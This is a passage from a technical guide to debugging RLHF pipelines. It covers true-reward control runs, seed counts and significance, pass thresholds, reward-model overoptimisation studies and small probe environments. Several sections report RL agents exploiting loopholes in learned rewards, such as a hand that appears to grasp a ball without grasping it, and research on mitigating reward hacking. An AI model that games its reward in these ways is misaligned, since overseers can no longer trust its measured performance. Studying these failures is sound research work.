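For language models, the verifier should receive exactly the text that the reward model would receive, after any truncation, and its score should go through the same normalisation and token placement. In Lambert's example from the first section, the reward lands on a padding slot. That bug would make a true-reward run fail if the run used the shared placement code. If the verifier had its own placement code, the bug would appear only in the learned-reward run and look like a bad reward model. Even a well-designed control leaves some code untested, including the reward model's own tokenisation and forward pass.

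### Changing one part of the reward at a time

Once the true-reward run passes, the developer can move to human feedback in three steps, each of which adds one source of error.

| Reward | What it adds | What to suspect if this is the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. True reward | Nothing | Environment, optimiser, settings, joining code or evaluation; or a true reward that comes too rarely |
| 2. Frozen reward model fitted to synthetic labels | A fitted function | Too few comparisons, clips unlike what the policy later does, a poor fit, bad scaling |
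| 3. Reward model retrained during the run, still on synthetic labels | A reward that changes | The retraining schedule, old rewards left in memory, jumps in scale after retraining |
| 4. The same, with human labels | People | Rater mistakes, a faulty labelling interface, or raters who judge by something other than the true reward |

Christiano and colleagues' comparison covered steps 1, 3 and 4. Step 2 is worth adding because a frozen reward model is much easier to inspect than a changing one. Step 3 does not apply to the many language-model pipelines that fit the reward model once and never retrain it.

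A pipeline can fail step 2 and pass step 3. A frozen model is fitted on a fixed set of clips, so the policy may move into situations where the model's scores are meaningless, and retraining can correct this. Before blaming the fitting code, the developer should check that the clips cover a range of skill. Saved policies from the true-reward run are a convenient source of clips, since they range from random play to success.

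At steps 2 and 3 the developer should plot both the learned return, which the policy is trained on, and the true return. If the learned return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the optimiser is working and the learned reward is wrong. If neither rises, the learned reward may still be good, and the developer should first check the scale and the joining code.

Between steps 3 and 4, one can also replace 10% of the synthetic labels with coin flips, to match the rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allow for. If training works with the coin flips but fails with human labels, the raters are probably making systematic errors or want something different from the true reward.

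### How many runs a verdict needs

Suppose correct code succeeds on one seed in three, roughly the rate Rahtz reports. The chance that three runs all fail is then $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30%. If a developer initially puts the chance of a bug at 50% and assumes buggy code always fails, three failures should make them only 77% sure of a bug. Correct code still fails seven times in a row 5.9% of the time and eight times in a row 3.9% of the time, so it takes eight runs to bring the chance that correct code fails every run below 5%. In general, if correct code succeeds with probability $p$, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy $(1-p)^n < 0.05$.

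| Success rate of correct code | Runs needed before "all failed" is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 33% | 8 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |

The calculation only limits the chance of rejecting correct code. Buggy code often succeeds on some seeds. If it succeeds on one in ten, it has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight runs, so a single success is weak evidence that the code is correct. With 20 runs and a requirement of four successes, correct code would fail the test 6% of the time and this buggy code would pass it 13% of the time. An easier task, where correct code almost always succeeds, usually gives a clear answer with much less compute.

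When the question is how far apart two average scores are, the number of seeds depends on how much scores vary. Verma uses a standard formula for the seeds needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score across seeds, and the constants give a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With Verma's $\sigma$ of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Few language-model projects could run that many seeds, but the difference a control is meant to detect is usually larger. At the same $\sigma$, a gap of 30 points would show up in almost any pair of runs. On a task where runs score either 0 or 1 and a third succeed, $\sigma$ is 0.47, and detecting the same gap takes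 39 seeds per group.

A small pilot can badly underestimate $\sigma$. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example where a comparison needs 17 seeds but an unlucky pilot of five suggests 7. Colas and colleagues also compared two groups of five DDPG runs on Half Cheetah and found a significant difference ($p = 0.031$), although both groups used the same code. Henderson and colleagues also found a significant difference ($p = 0.0016$) when they split ten identically configured TRPO runs into two groups of five. Small samples also often miss real differences. In another example from Colas and colleagues, five seeds per group had a 51% chance of missing a difference of 1,382 points between two versions of DDPG, and ten seeds had a 19% chance.

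Published advice on the number of seeds differs. Henderson and colleagues decline to give a number and suggest a power calculation. Colas and colleagues recommend running a pilot of at least 20 runs, using more seeds than the power calculation gives, and comparing the two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows them to have different variances. They advise against using fewer than 20 runs for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this minimum with an example in which several intervals computed from 10 runs of one algorithm missed the true mean, and accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs.

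Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found bootstrap intervals reliable with 10 runs per game, but they pooled the scores from 26 Atari games, which gave them 260 scores. Intervals from three runs were too narrow even with pooling, and they say the method is less useful for one task with few runs. A control usually involves one task, so it is closer to Colas and colleagues' situation.

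Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It suits comparisons across many games but can hide the failures a control is meant to detect. If a bug ruins one run in five and the others score 1, the interquartile mean is still 1. With a handful of runs on one task, it is better to plot every run.

Using the same seeds in both runs doesn't greatly reduce the number of seeds needed, because the policies diverge after the first updates. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed seed may not even reproduce a run exactly on a GPU, and that it might favour one algorithm over another. Lowering $\sigma$ helps more. In one of Verma's experiments, a version of the model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual $\sigma$, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 6.

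For language models, the limited size of the test set is another source of noise. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. Adding questions makes the score of one trained model more precise, but it doesn't help predict the result of training with another seed.

### What counts as a pass

A fixed threshold, such as 90% of the expert's score, is the easiest criterion to apply. A language-model test covered in a later section uses 95%. The threshold has to be well above what a policy can score without doing the task, and a run on an uninformative reward can help to establish that score. Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn about 130 in the Swimmer task by curling up and flailing, compared with averages of 107 for PPO and 214 for TRPO. A threshold of 100 would therefore pass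 an agent that can't swim. They recommend showing videos of the trained policy as well as its returns.

The pass threshold should apply to the true reward or an independent measure of quality, since the learned reward can rise even when the outputs are bad. Huang and colleagues trained summarisation models on four seeds per size and kept the failed runs. Two runs of the smallest model reached higher training reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to write words without spaces between them.

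If nobody knows what score is attainable, the developer can compare the new code with an implementation that is trusted on the same task with the same settings. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO on Half Cheetah with the same settings, and their average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The comparison also needs a tolerance, because a test that finds no significant difference may have too few runs. With a tolerance of 0.10, the new code passes if the whole 95% interval for its score minus the trusted implementation's score lies above −0.10. An average difference of −0.02 with an interval from −0.20 to 0.16 is inconclusive, so the developer needs more seeds.

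Matching a published learning curve is a stricter test than matching a final score, because the new code must also improve at the same rate. Hugging Face did this for OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code on tasks such as making text more positive, and got nearly identical curves. The reference curves came from learned rewards, so the test works even when nobody knows the true reward. It shows whether the new optimiser behaves like the old one, but not whether the reward was any good. It also requires repeating the original conditions, which can be difficult. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so Hugging Face substituted similar datasets, and the original code would run only on one specific type of eight-GPU machine.

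Papers also differ in whether they report the best score reached during training or the final one. Agarwal and colleagues found that an Atari algorithm called DER scored far above CURL, a supposedly better rival, when both were measured by their best score, as CURL had been.

Hugging Face also used a more direct test that needs no learning curve. The team recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code, fed them to the new code, and compared the policies after the first two epochs of training. Since both versions trained on the same recorded data, sampling noise could not explain a large difference. The new code used PyTorch and the old code TensorFlow, and the updates didn't match:

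| After two epochs | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

The cause was a difference in how PyTorch and TensorFlow implement the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, and PyTorch in effect shrinks that constant early in training. With Adam's usual settings, the constant is about 32 times smaller on the first step in PyTorch than in TensorFlow, so the first updates are larger. On GPT-2, final performance was about the same with either version, so a test of final scores would have missed the difference. On the larger GPT-2 XL, the PyTorch version made more aggressive updates and the KL divergence spiked, reaching 17.5 on one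 seed.

### Tuning on the true reward

Most algorithms need some tuning. If the developer tunes the settings on the true reward and then uses them unchanged with the learned one, the learned-reward run is at a disadvantage, and part of the gap between the two runs comes from the tuning. If the developer tunes separately for each reward, the runs differ in their settings as well as their reward. It makes sense to start with identical settings and, if a gap appears, to tune separately for each reward, with searches of the same size, and see whether the gap remains.

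A more serious error is to choose the learned-reward run's settings by its true return and then report the result as if the true reward had been unknown. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, argue that this is standard practice in imitation learning and makes methods look better than they would be in real use, where there is no true reward to tune on. A recent example is *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), which evaluates each configuration ten times during training, scores it by the highest of the ten average environment rewards, and picks the configuration with the highest score. Taking a maximum also inflates the score. If the evaluations differed only by noise, the best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the policy's true performance.

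To measure how much the choice of settings matters, Hussenot and colleagues trained three imitation algorithms on nine simulated tasks, using 100 configurations and five seeds for each algorithm on each task. They then simulated developers who try 25 configurations and keep the best. When the developers chose by true return, all three algorithms matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. On the four robot-hand tasks, all three performed much worse when the developers used substitutes for the true return.

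The best substitute was the distance between the states the policy visited and those in the demonstrations. Developers who used it to choose both the algorithm and the settings got returns close to the demonstrator's. The learned reward was a poor guide, partly because adversarial methods keep changing it, so scores from different runs aren't comparable. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) tries to correct for this by dividing the agent's learned reward by the expert's under the same discriminator, so that the discriminator's errors may cancel.

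Developers can also tune on a related task where the true reward is known, but Hussenot and colleagues found that settings often transfer badly to other tasks. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the adversarial method's best settings for the one-legged Hopper robot scored 1.19 on Hopper, 0.83 on Half Cheetah and 0.12 on Ant. If a true-reward run passes on one robot and the learned-reward run fails on another, the cause may be the settings rather than the code or the learned reward.

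## Experiments that train on both the true and the learned reward

Most later experiments of this kind follow the pattern Christiano and colleagues set in 2017. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with the true reward, synthetic labels or human labels, and scored all of them by the true reward. Each human-label curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games.

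The researchers tried to keep the runs comparable. They used optimiser settings that already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on the robots they adjusted only the entropy bonus, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. On Atari they scaled the learned reward to suit the settings used for the true reward. They also hid information that would have revealed the true reward. They covered the on-screen score with a black box so that the reward learner couldn't read it, and they replaced early episode endings with a penalty, because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the task. They removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' reward because a rater can't see torque in a video.

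### Where the learned reward matched the true one in 2017

On the robots, 700 synthetic labels nearly matched the true reward in every task, and 1,400 did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Training on the learned reward was less stable, though, and varied more between runs. Human labels were typically a little less effective than synthetic ones, and in the worst cases about half as efficient. On Ant, however, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

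The Atari results were more mixed.

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Reached a similar level, but more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never matched it, though the agent improved a lot |
| Enduro | Both did badly |

Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game mostly did as well as agents trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. An unlucky random seed could also explain the failure, since there was only one run per game.

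In Enduro, the true reward comes too rarely to train the agent well. The agent scores by overtaking cars, which seldom happens in random play, so the optimiser learned little from either the true reward or the synthetic labels. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the one trained on the true reward.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a version of DQN, the deep form of Q-learning, as the optimiser instead. In a comparison without demonstrations, the new optimiser scored about 1,600 points on Enduro from 6,800 labels, against 0 for the 2017 optimiser with 5,500, so the 2017 optimiser's exploration had been the obstacle on that game. But scores fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on BeamRider and from 13,000 to 5,800 on Qbert.

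Christiano and colleagues also tried giving the reward learner each clip's exact true reward instead of a comparison. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that exact values are hard to fit. In another experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the learned reward then sometimes captured only part of the game, and the agent avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies.

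### Tracing a low score to one of four causes

In their main experiments, Ibarz and colleagues gave the agent expert demonstrations as well as comparisons. The table shows its scores next to those of the same algorithm, DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), trained on the true reward. Each learned-reward score is the average of three runs. Each run used 6,800 synthetic labels, plus automatic labels that ranked clips from the demonstrations above clips of the early agent.

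| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is unequal, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience while the true reward covers all of it. That matters for judging how efficiently a method uses feedback, but the full true reward is the right comparison for locating a fault. A bigger worry is that the table cites the original DQfD paper for the true-reward agent, so the two sets of runs may differ in more than the reward.

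Such a difference could matter a lot in Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a penalty smaller than the points the agent could earn by staying down and shooting, so the agent never learned to surface in any of their set-ups. If the true-reward agent trained with ordinary game endings, part of the gap between 500 and 12,400 comes from the environment.

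The paper's more lasting contribution is a procedure for separating the causes of a low score. With synthetic labels, a low score can come from a reward model that fits its data badly or from an agent that fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also come from random labelling mistakes or from raters who want something other than the game score.

Ibarz and colleagues checked the fit by plotting the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect fit would be a straight line. With synthetic labels, most games came reasonably close, so a poor fit was not the main problem. Comparisons do lose some information about the size of rewards. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, and the reward model can only learn the difference between 11 and 100 from other pairs.

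Human raters mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs. To separate the effect of these mistakes from that of the raters' aims, a further test added random mistakes to the synthetic labels. That much noise had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In other games, the raters' aims explain more. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Human shaping had helped on Ant and Enduro in 2017, but in these later experiments human labels beat synthetic ones only on Beamrider, so it's risky to count on raters to improve on the true reward.

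Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that they had blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames. This difference alone cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. A true-reward run with the same demonstrations and preprocessing should also have failed, which would have shown that the reward model was not the cause.

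### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Synthetic labels that are always right make reward learning look easier than it is. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark around simulated raters, or teachers, that read the true reward but answer imperfectly. Its four tasks are two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, all harder than the small diagnostic tasks of DERAIL, which the next section covers. The teachers choose between clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the sum for clip $i$ is

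$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_{i,t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$ and $H$ is the clip's length. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip (it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient). With $\gamma$ below 1, the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
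| Stoc | Chooses at random by the formula, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
| Equal | Calls near-ties equal |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third |

Lee and colleagues tested two preference-learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with ten runs per condition. PEBBLE uses the SAC optimiser, and PrefPPO is the 2017 method with PPO. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walker, Skip and Equal worked better than Oracle, the perfect teacher.

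The result for Mistake looks worse than Ibarz and colleagues' finding that 5% to 10% noise did little harm in most Atari games. The tasks, algorithms and numbers of labels differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a given error rate is safe. A 10% error rate also differs from replacing 10% of labels with coin flips, the test suggested in the previous section, which makes only 5% of labels wrong because half the flips come out right.

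In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues score the walking tasks by dividing the average return from preference learning by the average return from training on the true reward. This ratio makes tasks comparable but doesn't show how good the true-reward run was. If training on the true reward gives a return of 1,000 and training on the learned reward gives 300, the ratio is 0.30. If a broken optimiser reaches only 320 on the true reward, the same 300 gives a ratio of 0.94 and looks like a success. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report both returns.

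### A reward that trains one agent but not the next

In these experiments, the policy usually learned alongside the reward. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from their best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This never worked significantly better than joint training, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the new agent had found loopholes in the reward model. During joint training, raters can mark such behaviour down as soon as it appears in the clips.

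McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied this failure systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In their terms, the sampler is the agent that trains alongside the reward, and a relearner is a new agent trained on the frozen result. On Half Cheetah, they used synthetic labels and kept the number of comparisons fixed while varying how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer training improved the sampler's score but made the relearners perform worse.

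McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data is the cause. A sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running. The reward model then learns to rank good gaits but gets few examples of the progress from flailing to running, which a new agent has to go through. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range of skill.

Both the true-reward run and the ordinary learned-reward run can pass even when the finished learned reward is useless for training a new policy from scratch. The true-reward run doesn't use the learned reward at all. In the learned-reward run, the policy trained on the reward as it changed, and by the end it needed guidance only near the behaviour it had already learned. Gleave and colleagues' maze rewards from AIRL had the same defect.

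The remedy is to add a third arm, in which the developer freezes the final learned reward, trains a new policy on it from a new random start, and measures the true return. If this arm fails but the same optimiser passed on the true reward, the fault is in the learned reward, somewhere outside the sampler's usual behaviour. Plotting the learned and true returns together again helps distinguish a loophole, as in Hero, from a reward that gives an untrained policy too little guidance.

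A relearner can also fail because the reward model is wrong about states the sampler rarely visited, not only because of a gap in the path from bad to good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues used a small gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler seldom left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes assigned high rewards there by chance. The researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, which rules out a training failure. With a single reward network, some relearners beat their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks reduced the chance errors, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so an experimenter who evaluated only the samplers would have missed the improvement.

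A developer who plans to reuse the learned reward with a larger network or a better algorithm needs to run the third arm. The arm is unnecessary if the developer needs only the trained policy, in the environment where it trained, because the reward can then be discarded. Language-model developers usually train on a frozen reward model anyway, but a reward model that passes the test with one language model may fail it with another. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so that the second model learns very slowly.

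### A large reward model as the stand-in truth

For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's score for its responses.

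The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with simple formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each combination of reward model and method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for PPO. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test. They had chosen it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, where the divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is about 5.9, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10.

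Like other synthetic labels, the gold model's labels rule out human error. The gold score eventually fell under both PPO and best-of-n, so a bug in the PPO code can't fully explain the drop. Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had found 700 enough for the simulated robots, so the number of labels that suffices in a simulator doesn't reliably predict how many a language model needs.

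Scoring policies with the gold model shows only how well they did. Measuring how well the optimiser could have done with the right reward requires training on the gold model itself, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM.

The method assumes that the gold model resembles human judgement in the ways that matter. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the fitted models, to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A larger gold model can still share errors with the fitted models. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models might make their results misleading. If both overrate long answers, for example, a drift towards long answers looks like real improvement.

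A successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family and fits Qwen models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to up to 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons. It examines how the gain in gold reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$ as well as on the allowed divergence $K$.

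Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws then lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean on average. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, and the data say nothing about the quality of any other response. A separate argument limits the gain from a divergence of $K$ to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

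$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The simpler form $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ fitted their measurements closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. When data are the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%. A learned-reward run with no bugs can therefore stay well behind a true-reward run even with ten times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues optimised with best-of-n and with a method that tilts the model towards higher-scoring responses, so their fit may not hold for PPO.

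### Oracle agents in recent papers

Synthetic labels are still common in robotics research. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) labels pairs of clips from Meta-World, the source of B-Pref's robot-arm tasks, by comparing their total true reward. It averages its results over three seeds. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced human labels, but on simulated tasks where it can still measure the true score or success rate.

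Some papers also include an agent with access to the true reward, often called an "oracle", but this agent isn't always a matched control. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a method that learns from preferences beat the oracle, DPT, on Meta-World. DPT is a different algorithm that learns by supervised training, so the comparison is between two whole systems and doesn't show that preferences are a better signal than rewards.

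*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes much closer to the design in the previous section. Its tasks are four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a loophole in the observed reward. In Half Cheetah, for example, the robot earns a bonus for running fast with its front tip close to the ground, as though a speed sensor were failing. When an experience has a surprising reward, the paper's method, MCVL, trains one copy of the agent with the experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

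Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with the unmodified learner trained on the observed reward, the same learner trained on the true reward (the Oracle), and an agent that stopped learning after pretraining. All four had the same settings, starting weights and initial data, and each was run with ten seeds. The Oracle did well while the unmodified learner exploited the loopholes, so the fault was in the reward, not the learner. MCVL ended close to the Oracle in all seven tasks, meaning that their intervals overlapped. In three gridworlds it reached that level faster than the Oracle, perhaps because discarding disruptive experiences early on made learning smoother. MCVL's average on Half Cheetah was slightly lower, and Opryshko and colleagues set no tolerance in advance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two perform equally.

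The most informative comparison was with an additional arm that removed MCVL's filter and trained the agent on a reward model fitted to the pretraining data and then frozen. This simpler method matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, so the filter wasn't necessary in those tasks. Without this arm, a reader could have credited the filter with those successes. In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, the simpler method failed badly, with nine of ten seeds scoring below the worst Oracle seed, while MCVL matched the Oracle.

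### From simulators to tasks without a true reward

The result of a matched pair of runs holds for one task and one set of settings, but it has to carry over to tasks with no known reward, where nobody can repeat the experiment. Some evidence suggests that it can. After their comparisons on known rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the same parameters to teach behaviours that had no reward function. The Hopper robot learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, Half Cheetah learned to move on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. But they gave the feedback themselves and judged success by eye. The new tasks also used the same simulators as the earlier tests, and the robot tasks used the same bodies.

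Passing a test in these simulators is probably better evidence that the optimiser will work on other tasks than that the reward learner will, because the simulators' true rewards are unusually simple. Christiano and colleagues' robot rewards are quadratic in a few features, and McKinney and colleagues describe Half Cheetah's as essentially linear. A network that recovers such a function from 700 comparisons may still fail to learn what people want from a conversation.

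Human raters can also be fooled in ways that a simulated teacher can't. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A teacher that reads the ball's true position from the simulator would never have rewarded this, so the pipeline could have passed every test with synthetic labels and still failed with human raters.

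## Small diagnostic tasks with known answers

A true-reward run on a full benchmark tests every shared part of the pipeline at once, which makes it a slow way to find a bug. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Diaz et al., 2019) reports that one run of DQN on an Atari game took four CPU days and 64 GB of memory, while a run on one of the paper's toy tasks took 35 seconds on a single laptop core. The Atari run therefore used about 10,000 times as much processor time. Benchmark scores are also noisy across seeds, and a low score doesn't show which part of the code is at fault, because an Atari game combines image processing, exploration and delayed rewards.

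*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) describes a typical case. A researcher believes that better exploration would raise the score on a hard task, adds a new exploration method, and sees no improvement after days of training. The score would be the same whether the method failed to improve exploration or exploration was never the bottleneck.

In ordinary software, a unit test checks one small piece of code against a known answer. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a probe environment, a task so small that the developer can work out the correct values and policy by hand. Training on a probe still uses the ground-truth reward, but the developer can check the learned value of every state against the correct one, as well as comparing the final score with a target.

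### Five probes

The best-known sequence of probes comes from a blog post on debugging by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher. AgileRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library, implements the sequence, and its *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* explains which part of the code to suspect when each probe fails.

| Probe | Observation | Actions | Reward | Correct answer | Suspect if it fails |
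|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | Always 0 | One | 1, then the episode ends | Value 1 | The value network's loss |
| Observation-dependent reward | 0 or 1 at random | One | −1 for observation 0, +1 for observation 1 | Values −1 and 1 | The value network's learning |
| Delayed reward | 0, then 1 | One | 0, then 1 | Values 0.99 and 1, if $\gamma = 0.99$ | Discounting |
| Choice | Always 0 | Two | −1 for one action, +1 for the other | Always take the +1 action | The policy's loss or updates |
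| Matching | 0 or 1 at random | Two | +1 if the action matches the observation, −1 otherwise | Always match | The algorithm as a whole, batching, or settings |

The order matters because each probe is easiest to interpret once the earlier ones have passed. The probes with constant, observation-dependent and delayed rewards allow only one action, so they test the value function alone. (GRPO has no value function, so only Choice and Matching apply to it.) Suppose the code trains the value function correctly but, in the policy update, pairs each action with an observation from another episode. Choice can't detect this bug because all its observations are 0. In Matching, the bug would remove the relation between observations and good actions, so the policy would keep choosing more or less at random.

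AgileRL also has versions of these probes with small images as observations and with continuous actions. In the continuous version of Choice, the action $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward is $-(1-a)^2$, so the policy should learn to output 1. AgileRL also has probes for language models, which belong with the tests in a later section.

### Wrong values that identify the bug

The delayed-reward probe is worth working through by hand because different bugs lead to different wrong values. Let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the values of observations 0 and 1. The last step gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so $V_1 = 1$. The step before gives a reward of 0 and leads to observation 1, so $V_0 = 0 + \gamma V_1 = \gamma$. The table uses $\gamma = 0.5$ to make the differences large.

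| Fault | What the code computes | $V_0$ | $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $V_1 = 1$, $V_0 = \gamma V_1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| No discounting | $V_1 = 1$, $V_0 = V_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| One discount too many | $V_1 = \gamma$, $V_0 = \gamma V_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Every step treated as the end of an episode | $V_1 = 1$, $V_0 = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| Reward attached one step early | $V_1 = 0$, $V_0 = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| End of episode ignored, last observation repeats | $V_1 = 1 + \gamma V_1$, $V_0 = \gamma V_1$ | 1 | 2 |
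| End of episode ignored, next episode follows | $V_1 = 1 + \gamma V_0$, $V_0 = \gamma V_1$ | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Three of the faults give $V_0 = 1$, so the developer has to check both values. Correct code cannot produce a value above 1, because the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. The last two rows show the same bug. The code adds the discounted value of the next observation without checking whether the episode has ended, so the result depends on what the environment returns after the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bug among those worth testing for explicitly, along with off-by-one errors in the advantage computation.

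In AgileRL's version, observation 1 repeats after the last step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so code that ignored the end of the episode would push $V_1$ towards 100 and $V_0$ towards 99. Each full update would close only 1% of the remaining gap, so after ten updates from zero, $V_1$ would be about 9.6.

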